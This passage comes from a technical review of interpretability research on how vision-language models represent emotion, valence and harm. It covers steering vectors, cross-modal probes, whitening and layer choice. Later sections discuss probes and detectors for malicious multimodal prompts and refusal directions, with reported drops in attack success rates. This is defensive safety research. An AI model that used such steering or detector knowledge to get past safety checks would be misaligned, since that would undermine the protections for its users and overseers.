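$$v_{\text{story}} = a\,c + \sqrt{1-a^{2}}\;s, \qquad v_{\text{picture}} = a\,c + \sqrt{1-a^{2}}\;p$$

where $c$ is a shared direction, $s$ and $p$ are specific to stories and pictures, and all three have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The cosine between the two vectors is then $a^{2}$. A cosine of 0.25 gives $a = 0.5$, so each vector has a shared part half as long as the whole. If the later layers respond only to $c$, the two vectors will have equal effects despite their low cosine.

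One experiment supports this. Xing and colleagues aligned the three models with one another, averaged each emotion's vectors over the models and sources, and split Qwen3-VL's AffectNet vectors into a part inside the space spanned by these averages and a part outside it. Adding the inside part raised the log probability of that emotion by 5.14, while adding the outside part raised it by only 0.68. This shows that much of a vector can have little effect. But the experiment doesn't fully isolate what stories and pictures share, because the averages included four picture sources, one of them AffectNet.

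### Holding out one emotion

The picture vectors might also be a rotated copy of the story vectors. Suppose happiness, fear and sadness lie in a plane at 120° to each other in both sets, but the picture set is rotated by 75° within that plane. Each story vector then has a cosine of only 0.26 with its picture counterpart, even though the angles between the emotions are the same in both sets.

Fitting a rotation to all six pairs can't test this, because in 4,096 dimensions a rotation can line up almost any two sets of six vectors. The cosines after such a fit were 0.89 to 0.98 with real vectors, and still reached 0.86 when the researchers replaced one set of picture vectors with random directions.

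They therefore used leave-one-emotion-out alignment:

1. Set aside one emotion, such as fear.
2. Find the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that best maps the other five story vectors onto their picture counterparts. Many rotations fit equally well, so choose the one that changes the space least.
3. Apply this rotation to the story vector for fear and compute its cosine with the picture vector for fear.
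4. Repeat for each of the six emotions and average the cosines.
5. Shuffle the emotion labels of one set 500 times and repeat the whole procedure each time. Count the real average as evidence if it is more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

For AffectNet and the two synthetic picture sets, the average cosine was 0.29 to 0.53, and all 27 comparisons with story vectors passed the test. For RAF-DB, the average cosine was only 0.08 to 0.21, and four of nine comparisons passed. The six emotion vectors add up to zero before scaling, so the other five carry some information about the held-out one. But that is also true of the shuffled sets, so it can't explain why the real labels did better.

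The shared arrangement doesn't explain why story vectors steer the model on pictures, since the researchers added those vectors without rotating them. If a story vector were just a rotated copy of the picture vector, adding it unchanged should have had little effect, as happens with vectors from a different model.

### Carrying emotion vectors between models

Ministral-3's emotion vectors have cosine similarities of about zero with Qwen3-VL's, whatever their source. When Xing and colleagues added Ministral-3's AffectNet vectors directly to Qwen3-VL, the log probability of the added emotion rose by only 0.04.

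They ran the same 3,000 ImageNet photographs through both models and found the rotation that best mapped one model's activations onto the other's, without using the emotion vectors or any emotion labels. After this rotation, Ministral-3's vectors had an average cosine of 0.47 with Qwen3-VL's own and raised the log probability by 3.33, about two-thirds as much as Qwen3-VL's own vectors did. When they used neutral faces instead of ImageNet photographs to find the rotation, the figures were 0.70 and 4.11.

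The same rotation, fitted on ordinary ImageNet photographs, also worked for vectors from stories. After the rotation, Ministral-3's story vectors had a cosine of only 0.29 with Qwen3-VL's, but adding them to Qwen3-VL when it was shown a face still raised the log probability of the added emotion by 3.01.

For Gemma 3, the researchers used the vectors averaged over the three main models, again translated with ImageNet photographs. At a fifth of the earlier strength, these raised the log probability by 3.35 in the 12-billion-parameter version and 3.16 in the 27-billion one, compared with 3.66 and 4.04 for the models' own vectors. On average, they didn't lower the log probabilities of the other emotions, so the effect was less selective than in Qwen3-VL.

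### What changes in the answers

A large rise in log probability doesn't always change the answer. On RAF-DB photographs, adding Qwen3-VL's picture vectors changed its answer about the person's emotion 47% of the time on average. Its answer about the person's gender changed only 2% of the time, so the vectors didn't simply disrupt the model's vision. Xing and colleagues also measured how each vector changed the log odds of "safe" against "dangerous", where a negative number is a shift towards "dangerous":

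| Added emotion | Emotion answers changed (RAF-DB) | Shift in "safe" versus "dangerous" (RAF-DB) | Shift in "safe" versus "dangerous" (AffectNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 79% | −2.60 | −1.42 |
| Fear | 54% | −1.98 | −1.13 |
| Sadness | 62% | +0.52 | −0.30 |
| Disgust | 13% | +0.18 | −0.31 |
| Surprise | 38% | +0.83 | +0.51 |
| Happiness | 38% | +0.77 | +0.59 |

The disgust vector had the weakest effect. In a further test on 3,500 AffectNet photographs, adding it made the model answer "disgusted" for only 32 (about 1%), while the other vectors produced their own emotions for 14% to 60% of the photographs tested. The main steering tests used only photographs that the model had already labelled correctly, so most showed clear expressions. Qwen3-VL named the right emotion for only 47.6% of all the AffectNet validation photographs for the six emotions.

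The "safe" and "dangerous" results look more like a response to threat than to unpleasantness in general. The anger and fear vectors made "dangerous" more likely, but the vectors for sadness and disgust, which are just as unpleasant, had small effects that changed sign between the two collections. This is only weak evidence against a general good-bad signal, because subtracting the average of mostly unpleasant emotions may have removed much of that signal from the sadness and disgust vectors.

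The vectors may do more than change how the model reads the face. In another test, the researchers kept the picture and the added vector the same but asked how the assistant felt, or how someone who wasn't in the picture felt. On AffectNet photographs, the log probability of the added emotion rose by 1.61 and 1.63 respectively, compared with 2.37 for a matching question about the person in the picture. A person's expression tells us little about how someone outside the picture feels, so part of the effect may come from making words such as "angry" more likely in any answer about feelings. The gender question can't rule this out, because its answers don't include emotion words. The shifts for anger and fear on the "safe" and "dangerous" answers are better evidence that the vectors affect more than a few emotion words, since those answers don't include them either.

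When the researchers removed the space spanned by the six vectors from Qwen3-VL's activations at the visual tokens, its accuracy on AffectNet faces fell from 98.6% to 78.1%. When they instead removed a random space with the same number of dimensions, accuracy was 99.0%. So these directions contribute to normal recognition, but the model could still name the emotion in most of these clear expressions without them, perhaps by using copies of the information elsewhere.

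### What the synthetic scenes show

The steering tests all used photographs of faces, so they mainly concern depicted emotion. The synthetic scenes are more relevant to how good or bad a scene is.

The emotion vectors from scenes had a clear valence axis in all three models. Their first component explained 43% to 46% of the variance and correlated with human valence ratings at 0.97 or 0.98. The second component correlated with arousal at 0.64 to 0.79. The scene vectors had cosines of 0.19 to 0.28 with the story vectors, and all nine comparisons passed the leave-one-emotion-out test. Their cosines with the AffectNet face vectors were higher, at 0.30 to 0.44. In these models, the direction for a frightening place therefore overlaps with the directions for a frightened face and a frightening story.

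These vectors could still reflect something other than an evaluation of the scene. The prompts named the emotion, and nobody filtered the pictures afterwards, so how the image generator depicts each emotion could account for some of the differences. If it tends to draw happy scenes in sunlight and frightening ones in the dark, brightness alone would separate them. The prompts also didn't exclude people, so some scenes may contain expressive faces. Xing and colleagues didn't test steering on scenes, so we don't know whether these vectors would change a VLM's judgement of one.

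### Other evidence that text directions act on images

Other studies have changed what models see, or draw, using directions from text. The cleanest demonstration involves objects instead of emotions. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, defined a direction for each word by its effect on the model's output:

$$v_t = J^{\top} u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the vector the model uses to score word $t$ at the output, and $J$ describes how, on average, a small change at an earlier layer changes the final layer. So $v_t$ is the direction at the earlier layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce word $t$.

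They used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from language models' word directions to those of Qwen3-VL-2B, at the point where picture patches leave its image encoder. They then applied the rotation to other words. When they showed Qwen3-VL two dogs side by side and added the rotated "elephant minus dog" direction to the patches in one half of the picture, its output described an elephant in that half only. Such edits worked in 92% of tests across 24 pairs of objects and four language models, three of them trained only on text. Edits using a rotation fitted to shuffled words never worked.

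Murphy and Brostow also found a possible reason why cosine similarity between average activations can mislead. When they averaged Qwen3-VL's patch activations over captioned images for each word, the arrangement of words had no detectable similarity to the arrangement in language models (the correlation was 0.07, and chance could produce up to 0.12). The correlation was 0.33 when they instead used directions defined by their effect on the output. Average activations contain much that has little influence on the answer, and the emotion vectors seem to have inert parts of this kind too.

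No rotation is needed when the VLM was built from the same language model. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* took a direction for "red" from the text-only Gemma 2 9B and added it at the picture positions of PaliGemma 2 10B while the model processed a yellow-orange image. The model reported orange when the direction was added at moderate strength and red at high strength. A text-derived direction for counting also raised the object-counting accuracy of another VLM, Idefics3, from 59.8% to 94.0%. For each dataset, the researchers chose whether to add the direction at picture positions, text positions or both, so the counting result may not depend on changes to the picture's representation.

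Zeng and colleagues tested emotion directly in three models that generate both text and images. They built one happy-sad direction from pairs of sentences and another from pairs of edited pictures, then used each to steer both text and image output. A judge model compared steered and unsteered outputs. On average, directions built from the other modality were 95% as effective as those built from the same modality as the output, for both images and text.

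In UniAR, the happy-sad directions from text and from pictures had a cosine of 0.47, but the average happy picture was more than ten times closer to the average sad picture than to the average happy sentence. Text and pictures thus occupy separate regions, but the step from sad to happy is similar in both. As with the VLMs, cosine only roughly predicted how well steering transferred, with a rank correlation of 0.38 across all the concepts and models. In Emu3.5, the text and picture directions had cosines near zero for every concept except colour, yet many of them still transferred.

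The main contrary result, described in the first section, is that Rajaram and colleagues could not steer LLaVA-NeXT's picture positions with text-derived directions, which came from either the output vectors of class names or the activations those names produced. To explain the failure, they used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once, and asked people whether each feature responded to the same thing in text and in pictures. The share that did so rose with depth, but they concluded that this happened too late, because by the later layers LLaVA-NeXT no longer used the picture positions for its descriptions.

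The emotion vectors show a similar change with depth. Halfway through Qwen3-VL, at layer 18, the anger vector from AffectNet faces favoured words for suits and family members, whereas the story vector already favoured words such as "angrily". By layer 24, the face vector also favoured words related to anger, such as "brutal". But adding vectors at the picture positions of layer 24 still changed the answers, so Qwen3-VL's later layers must still use those positions. Qwen3-VL therefore has layers where pictures and text already share effective directions and the picture positions still affect the answers. LLaVA-NeXT may have no such layers. This difference in timing may not be the whole explanation, because the studies also built their text directions differently. Xing and colleagues averaged over up to 1,200 stories per emotion, whereas Rajaram and colleagues used only the names of the classes.

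## Valence probes carried across text, sound and images

To test whether a model represents emotion similarly in stories and pictures, researchers can compare the emotion vectors from each. They can also train a probe on one kind of input, such as speech, and apply it unchanged to another, such as text. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) did this with omni-modal models, which take in sound as well as pictures and text. They also tested whether steering works best at the layer where a probe detects emotion best.

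Their main model was Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose language model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. They repeated parts of the study on Phi-4-Multimodal (32 layers) and MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36 layers). For each of five emotions (anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness), they collected 25 texts, 25 recordings and 25 pictures, for a total of 375 samples. At every layer, they averaged the residual stream over all of a sample's tokens and trained a linear probe to classify the emotion.

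### Why raw activations hide the emotion

A simple classifier that picks the emotion with the nearest average was right only 24% to 40% of the time on the raw activations, compared with 20% for guessing. It did poorly because one or two directions vary so much that they dominate the averages for every emotion. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) describes this as a common property of language models.

Wang and colleagues dealt with it by whitening the activations, which rescales them so that every direction varies equally. If $\mu$ is the average activation, $v_i$ the $i$-th principal component and $\lambda_i$ the variance along it, the whitened coordinates are

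$$\tilde{h}_i = \frac{v_i \cdot (h - \mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}$$

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first has a standard deviation of 100 for reasons unrelated to emotion, such as sample length. The second averages 1 for joy and −1 for sadness, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each emotion. With 25 samples per emotion, the two averages will typically differ by about 28 in the first coordinate by chance, but only by about 2 in the second, so the nearest-average classifier relies almost entirely on the first. After whitening, the typical difference is about 0.28 in the first coordinate and 1.8 in the second.

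With whitening, the same classifier was right more than 90% of the time. This accuracy is informative only if it is measured on held-out samples. When there are fewer samples than dimensions, full whitening puts all the training samples at equal distances from one another, so the classifier would label them perfectly even if the labels were shuffled. Wang and colleagues used cross-validation, which tests each sample with a probe that was not trained on it.

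Whitening can also change the results of association tests like the one Ghate and colleagues used to compare social groups. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) examined vectors from GPT-2, an early language model, and their average cosine similarity was 0.997. Whitening changed the effect size of one health-related association from −0.01 to 1.55. A low score on raw activations is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a good-bad signal, because the signal may be small compared with everything else in the activations.

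### From speech and pictures to text

Probes trained on one kind of input did better than chance on each of the others. They transferred best to text, where the probe trained on speech identified the right emotion 55.8% of the time and the one trained on pictures 56.8%, a difference of about one text out of 125. Some of the accuracy lost in transfer comes from changing the collection of samples rather than the modality. In a separate comparison, moving a probe between two collections of text lowered its accuracy by 16.5 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues attribute a further drop of 26.1 points to the change of modality.

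They then tested valence and arousal separately, with accuracies of 0.853 for valence and 0.696 for arousal. They compare both with 0.558, the figure for transfer from speech to text, so these results probably describe transfer from speech, not from pictures. They conclude that the shared structure follows valence and arousal more than individual emotions.

The three accuracies have different chance levels, however, and the main text of the paper gives none for the single axes. Joy and calm are pleasant and the other three emotions unpleasant, so a probe that always answered "unpleasant" would be right 60% of the time. The same holds for arousal, because anger, fear and joy are intense while calm and sadness are not. If Wang and colleagues divided the emotions in this way, the comparison looks different:

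| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Chance | Share of the distance from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of five emotions | 0.558 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Valence | 0.853 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Arousal | 0.696 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

Valence still transfers better than the five emotions do, but arousal transfers worse. As another check, suppose a probe names the right emotion 55.8% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. About 40% of its mistakes would still have the right valence, so its valence accuracy would be about 0.73. The same calculation gives 0.73 for arousal. The actual accuracy is well above 0.73 for valence and slightly below it for arousal.

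When Wang and colleagues removed the valence and arousal axes from the activations, accuracy on the five emotions fell to 0.176, about the level of guessing. Part of the drop comes from the choice of emotions, since the two axes together separate all of them except anger and fear. But if the difference between anger and fear had carried over perfectly, a probe could still have been right 60% of the time by recognising those two and guessing among the other three. So in Qwen2.5-Omni, little besides valence and arousal seems to carry over.

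This pattern replicated only partially in Phi-4-Multimodal. Only joy had a distinctive direction in both models. It is also the only one of the five emotions that is both pleasant and intense, so none of the others is similar enough to be confused with it.

### A transfer result that needs no transfer

In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) reports what looks like much stronger transfer. Radwan built a valence axis in several separate encoders by averaging each encoder's activations for each of nine emotions and taking the first principal component of those averages. In CLIP, the axis came from about 50 pictures per emotion and correlated at 0.636 with the valence ratings of 11,811 pictures. A probe trained on ratings reached 0.81, and random directions reached at most 0.112. This is good evidence that pleasantness is a large part of how CLIP separates emotional pictures, as the EMOIS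 results also suggested.

Radwan then trained a classifier on text scores and applied it to picture scores. It separated pleasant from unpleasant pictures with an AUC of 0.961. But this classifier has only two parameters, a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

$$p(\text{pleasant}) = \sigma(a s + b)$$

Here $s$ is the picture's score on the axis that Radwan built from pictures. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which any positive slope leaves unchanged, so the picture axis would reach 0.961 without a text classifier. Classifiers trained on sound and on brain recordings also got exactly 0.961 on the pictures. The result shows that each encoder has its own valence axis. Wang and colleagues ran a harder test, because their probe applied the same weights to text and speech within one model.

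### Neurons shared by voices and faces

A probe that transfers still doesn't tell us whether the model uses the shared information. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, tested this by switching off neurons, which here means single units inside the feed-forward networks. They studied two of the same models and Gemma 4 12B. For each emotion, they selected the 0.5% of neurons that responded most selectively to it in speech, then set those neurons to zero while the model named the emotion in photographs of faces. They also did the reverse. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points:

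| Model | Faces, speech neurons off: same emotion | Faces, speech neurons off: other emotions | Speech, face neurons off: same emotion | Speech, face neurons off: other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | −18.1 | +0.9 | −8.5 | +0.8 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −5.3 | −0.3 | −4.1 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −7.2 | −0.7 | −7.3 | +1.1 |

Switching off random sets of neurons of the same size changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points. The models answered with letters, and the order of the letters varied, so the neurons can't simply have favoured one letter. The overlap is partial, as in Gemma, where switching off the neurons selected from faces lowered accuracy on faces by 25.8 points, while switching off those selected from speech lowered it by 18.1.

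These neurons look specific to single emotions, which seems to conflict with the finding that mainly valence and arousal carry over. The selection method may explain this, because Zhao and colleagues ranked neurons by how much more often they fired for one emotion than for the next highest. A neuron that fired equally for anger, fear and sadness would score near zero, so the method would miss a general signal for "bad" even if the model had one.

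### The best layers for reading and for steering

Researchers often choose where to steer by finding the layer at which a probe is most accurate. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probes from speech and pictures were most accurate on text at layer 27, so Wang and colleagues added a joy vector there while the model answered 30 neutral prompts. The vector was the difference between the average activations on joyful and neutral samples, without the two largest principal components, and they scaled it to 12% of the length of the current activation. A separate classifier estimated how likely each answer was to express joy. The table shows how much steering raised this probability:

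| Layers steered | Change with joy vector | 95% interval | Change with random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |

At layer 27, the joy vector had no more effect than a random vector. Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold gap between the first and last rows and attribute it mainly to layer position. But the comparison also changes the number of layers from one to four, which changes the total size of the intervention.

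The result for layer 18 helps separate the effect of steering an earlier layer from the effect of steering more layers. Moving from layer 27 to layer 18 accounts for 0.131 of the total difference of 0.528, or about a quarter. The rest appeared only with steering at four layers. Subtracting the effects of the random vectors first raises the share due to the move to about a third. That share is uncertain because the interval for layer 18 includes zero. The ratio of 26 means little because its denominator is also indistinguishable from zero. Steering at four late layers would have made a fairer comparison.

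*Stories in Space* (2026) provides independent evidence that the number of layers steered matters. The effect of steering a language model at one layer disappeared after a few more layers, but the effect of steering over a range of layers lasted to the output.

The choice of layer also matters, and a larger experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this better than their headline comparison does. They steered each of the 28 layers separately, generating 16,800 answers. The effect was near zero in the first six layers and the last three, and peaked at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040).

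The effect at layer 27 is weak because it is the last layer. No later layer can respond to a vector added there, so the vector can only raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that a trained steering vector at the last layer worked this way, mostly on the first token of the answer. Wang and colleagues also applied the output matrix to earlier layers and found that the word for the target emotion typically did not enter the 50 most likely tokens until layer 23. They suggest that steering works best after the model has encoded the emotion but before it has selected words.

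### How far the two curves separate

Before comparing layers, Wang and colleagues set two criteria, either of which would count as a separation between reading and steering. One was a correlation below 0.30 between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers. The other was a distance of at least five layers between the two peaks. All three models passed on distance and failed on correlation:

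| Model | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Layers where the probe read valence well thus tended to be somewhat better for steering. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, where steering worked best. The accuracy curve is so flat that a small change in the data could move its peak by several layers. The evidence supports the conclusion that valence can be read well but steered badly at some layers, while the reverse is harder to find here.

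Wang and colleagues call the middle-to-late band an "architectural invariant", because all three steering peaks lie between 48% and 74% of the way through the network. Three models are few for that claim, and one of them hardly responded to steering. Four-layer joy steering raised the probability of joy by 0.415 in Phi-4-Multimodal but only 0.022 in MiniCPM-o-4.5, with an interval that includes zero, so the location of MiniCPM's peak may be noise. They also proposed a formula for the effect at layer $L$:

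$$\text{steer}(L) \propto \max(0,\ \text{probe}(L) - \theta) \times \max(0,\ L_{\max} - L - \tau)$$

The first factor requires readable information, and the second requires enough remaining layers to use it. With $\theta$ and $\tau$ fitted separately to each model, the formula predicted the peak exactly in Qwen but missed by one layer in Phi-4 and by nine in MiniCPM. The close matches are weak evidence for the formula because it has two adjustable parameters to match a single peak in each model.

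*Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), provides better support for the middle layers. They built emotion directions from pairs of pictures, one emotional and one that an image editor had made neutral. In Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 layers, steering with these directions worked mainly in layers 16 to 22.

The best direction can differ as well as the best layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions at the same layer:

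$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})$$

where $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within each class. A small $\lambda$ plays down directions that vary a lot, much as whitening does, and a very large one gives the ordinary difference of means. In three language models, steering for sentiment and truthfulness worked best closer to the difference of means than probing did, and this held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. They compared the directions at equal disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral text, so none could win merely by pushing harder.

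This may help explain why Radwan could read a valence axis in Qwen and Gemma models but could not steer them with it, although steering worked in Llama and Mistral models. Wang and colleagues steered a Qwen model with other vectors, and Xing and colleagues steered both Qwen and Gemma, so the failure probably reflects the choice of direction or layer more than the model family. In Radwan's ablation tests, removing the axis lowered sentiment accuracy by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points, but a separate classifier trained on the activations made those predictions. The drop shows that the classifier relied on information in the axis, but not whether the model's own answers would have changed.

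### A readable score that the model may not use

A probe at layer 27 might score the photograph of the man under the crate as very bad even if the activations it reads there don't affect whether the model tells him to move. Wang and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens, but at the last layer only the vector at the final position affects the next token. A probe at that layer could therefore get its accuracy from image positions that no longer affect the model's answer.

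Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that probe accuracy was a poor guide to which layers affected the answer in an image model trained to count objects. In the final layers, probes could recover the total with over 90% accuracy from the patches containing objects, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from a picture with a different total did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer, even though probes recovered the total poorly there.

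In Qwen3-VL-4B, the position that most affects the emotions in the model's description also changes with depth. Zhang and colleagues ran the model on a neutral picture and replaced some of its activations with those from the emotional version. Replacements had the most effect at the picture positions in layers 0 to 7, at the words of the question in layers 8 to 18, and at the last token of the prompt from layer 19 onwards. To test whether a model acts on a good-bad score, researchers would therefore have to change the score at several positions and depths.

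They would also have to measure something other than tone. The four-layer joy vectors raised the probability of joy by 0.334 when Qwen2.5-Omni responded to pictures, and in one example the model described a picture of anger in celebratory terms. A model could still recognise danger in a scene while describing it cheerfully. The vectors for unpleasant emotions were also much weaker. When GPT-5.5 judged answers to 150 text prompts, joy steering raised its estimate of joy by 0.246, while sadness and anger steering raised its estimates of those emotions by only 0.023 and 0.024.

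Models sometimes use the information a probe can read. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) tested four VLMs on diagrams. At positions where probes did well, it replaced the activations with their average over the whole dataset, and the models then made more mistakes about colours and shapes. The same experiment would work for the building site. Researchers would replace the score for the torn strap with the average score and check whether the model's answer still includes an instruction for the man to move.

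## Whether harm in text and in pictures lies along one direction

Researchers have built many probes for what they call harm, mostly to detect people misusing a chatbot. For that purpose, what matters is whether the model should answer a request. A harmful request differs from a harmful scene, and both differ from the model's readiness to refuse. Variations on the building-site photograph separate the three:

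| Photograph and request | Harm in the scene | Harm in the request | Readiness to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torn strap; "Describe this picture" | High | Low | Low |
| Sound strap; "How could I damage this strap without anyone noticing?" | Low | High | High |
| Sound strap; "Who is this man?", put to a model that declines to identify strangers | Low | Low | High |

A direction that separates malicious requests from ordinary ones could track how harmful the request is or how ready the model is to refuse it. It might not respond to the torn strap at all.

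### Fifty-five kinds of harm in text

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) tested whether different kinds of harmful request share a direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They took 10 prompts for each of 55 categories, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. For each category, they trained a linear probe to tell its prompts from 10 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset, so the label describes the request. The probes were about 90% accurate on held-out data, with little difference between categories.

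The researchers then applied singular value decomposition to the 55 weight vectors. This works like PCA but doesn't subtract the average first. If $a_i$ is the $i$-th largest singular value, the first $m$ directions account for this share of the vectors' total squared length:

$$\text{share}(m) = \frac{a_1^{2} + \dots + a_m^{2}}{a_1^{2} + \dots + a_{55}^{2}}$$

The effective rank is the smallest $m$ whose share reaches a chosen threshold. At a 95% threshold, it was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last. Qwen2 7B Instruct also had an effective rank of 1, but only at lower thresholds.

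If all 55 vectors have the same length and the same cosine with one another, a share of 95% requires a cosine of about 0.95. The probe for weapons is then almost the same vector as the probe for employment scams. One explanation is that the model has a single concept of harm. Another is that every probe used the same 10 harmless prompts. The problem is easiest to see with differences of means:

$$\mu_k - \mu_{\text{safe}} = (\bar{\mu} - \mu_{\text{safe}}) + (\mu_k - \bar{\mu})$$

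Here $\mu_k$ is the average activation for category $k$, and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average over all categories. The first bracket is the same for all 55 categories and contains everything that distinguishes the harmful prompts from those 10 harmless ones, including style and phrasing. If it is more than about four times as long as the second bracket, the effective rank will be 1, even if the first bracket has nothing to do with harm.

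Some other results suggest that the common part isn't purely harm. When Shah and colleagues listed the ten words that scored highest on the weapons probe at one layer and on the data-theft probe at another, the two lists shared nine words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". The probes also did much worse on new material. On harmful prompts from another collection and harmless maths problems, their combined accuracy averaged 65% across layers, compared with 50% for guessing. In Qwen2, they classified most of the harmful prompts as safe.

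A single direction doesn't hold all the information either. After removing each probe's direction from the activations, the researchers trained new probes, which were still right about 87% of the time. The new directions were also similar to one another, so harmful and harmless prompts differ along at least two directions.

Removing the dominant direction barely changed Llama's behaviour, with safe responses to 91 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 89 before. Steering had a larger effect. At the best setting, all 100 responses were safe, though Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Steering also cut the success rate of an automated attack on Llama from 94% to 50%, but Qwen2 showed no improvement. Singular value decomposition doesn't fix which way a direction points, so it is unclear whether steering made Llama represent the requests as more harmful or less. The direction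 may be useful for defence, but these results give little reason to think that Llama normally relies on it to recognise harm.

### Harm directions during training

The research institute Ai2 published checkpoints from throughout the training of its open model OLMo 3 7B, which allows a closer check. At each of 39 checkpoints, a difference of means gives a direction for each of seven kinds of harm, such as violence, hate speech and privacy violation, with Alpaca prompts again as the harmless class. On test prompts from the same sources, these directions separate harmful from harmless almost perfectly even at the first checkpoint, before the model has learned anything, so they must reflect differences in vocabulary and sentence structure. When the harmless test prompts keep the structure of the harmful ones, the directions score near chance at the first checkpoint and better at later ones.

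The high accuracy of Shah and colleagues' probes is therefore weak evidence of a concept of harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025), which examines why probes for malicious prompts fail to generalise, used a language model to reword instructions without changing their meaning. Testing a probe on reworded instructions shows whether it depends on familiar phrasing.

The OLMo directions are also not all the same. Those for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime and drug offences are similar to one another, but the direction for privacy violation remains quite different from them throughout training. The directions seem to share a component, with separate parts for particular harms. The seven directions use 1,000 prompts per category instead of 10, which may be why the differences between categories are easier to see.

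The model's directions for harm and refusal also develop at different times. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed OLMo 3 7B through 25 stages of training. He built three moral directions from stories, fables and ethical examples, and these had almost reached their final form by the end of the initial training on text. Later training rotated them by about 40 degrees, after which they stopped changing. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its counterpart from before the later training, about twice the matched random baseline.

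The early model has barely learned to refuse, so refusal can't contribute much to a harm direction found in it. This is less clear for the finished model. OLMo's harm directions change most when it first learns to follow instructions, which is also when it starts to learn what to refuse. Adding one of the later directions to the finished model makes it refuse far more often, sometimes almost every prompt in a mix of harmful and harmless ones. Subtracting the direction reduces refusals only slightly.

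### Probes on prompts with pictures

In *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for signals of harm in individual attention heads of VLMs. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and the researchers trained a separate linear probe on each head's output from just before the model began its answer. The malicious prompts came from MM-SafetyBench, a test set of 5,040 prompts that combine text and pictures. The researchers trained the probes on a tenth of the data and tested them on the rest. For more than half of the heads, the probe distinguished malicious from benign prompts with over 80% accuracy.

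A few heads still did so with only two training examples. Zheng and colleagues called these "safety heads" and built a simple detector from their outputs, which reduced the success rate of malicious prompts from over 80% to between 1% and 5%. LLaVA-1.5-7B had fewer safety heads when the input included a picture than when it was text alone. Safety training increased their number and raised the refusal rate from 42% to 81%.

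The label here describes the whole prompt, so a photograph of a kitchen knife counts as malicious if it comes with a question about how to hurt someone. MM-SafetyBench contains only unsafe prompts, so Zheng and colleagues took the safe ones from elsewhere. If the two sources differ in style, many heads could detect that difference without responding to harm, as the untrained OLMo network does.

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, didn't train a probe. They collected words that VLMs often use when refusing, such as "sorry", "unable" and "cannot", and made a vector $q$ with a 1 for each of these words and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. For each layer $l$, they converted the activation $h_l$ at the last position into word scores with the model's output matrix $U$, and compared the result with $q$:

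$$F_l = \cos\big(U^{\top} h_l,\ q\big)$$

The detector uses a few safe and unsafe examples to find the layers that respond most differently to the two. It adds up $F_l$ over those layers and flags the prompt if the total exceeds a threshold. On MM-SafetyBench, it separated malicious from benign prompts in LLaVA with an AUC of 0.997. Its average AUC over four test sets was 0.922 in LLaVA, 0.903 in CogVLM and 0.826 in Qwen-VL.

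Jiang and colleagues tested the detector against labels for malicious prompts, but it measures expected refusal. It would give a low score to a dangerous scene that the model was about to describe without refusing. It might also react to harmless prompts that call for sympathy, since condolences, like refusals, often begin with "sorry". Sun and colleagues' emotion axes have a similar problem, because part of their effect on refusals came from making particular words more or less likely.

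### Recognising an unsafe picture and calling it unsafe

Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, put the label on the picture itself. They assembled 1,567 pictures of 75 unsafe concepts, such as assault, self-harm and cyberbullying, and three experts checked that each picture showed its concept. They then gave eight VLMs three tests:

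1. To test recognition, they asked what the picture showed and offered four unsafe concepts to choose from.
2. To test judgement of pictures, they asked five questions such as whether the picture was safe for viewing on social media.
3. To test judgement of words, they named the concept in similar questions and replaced the picture with a blank one.

| Model | Recognised the concept | Judged the picture unsafe | Judged the named concept unsafe |
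|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 97% | 70% | 92% |
| LLaVA-13B | 95% | 58% | 95% |
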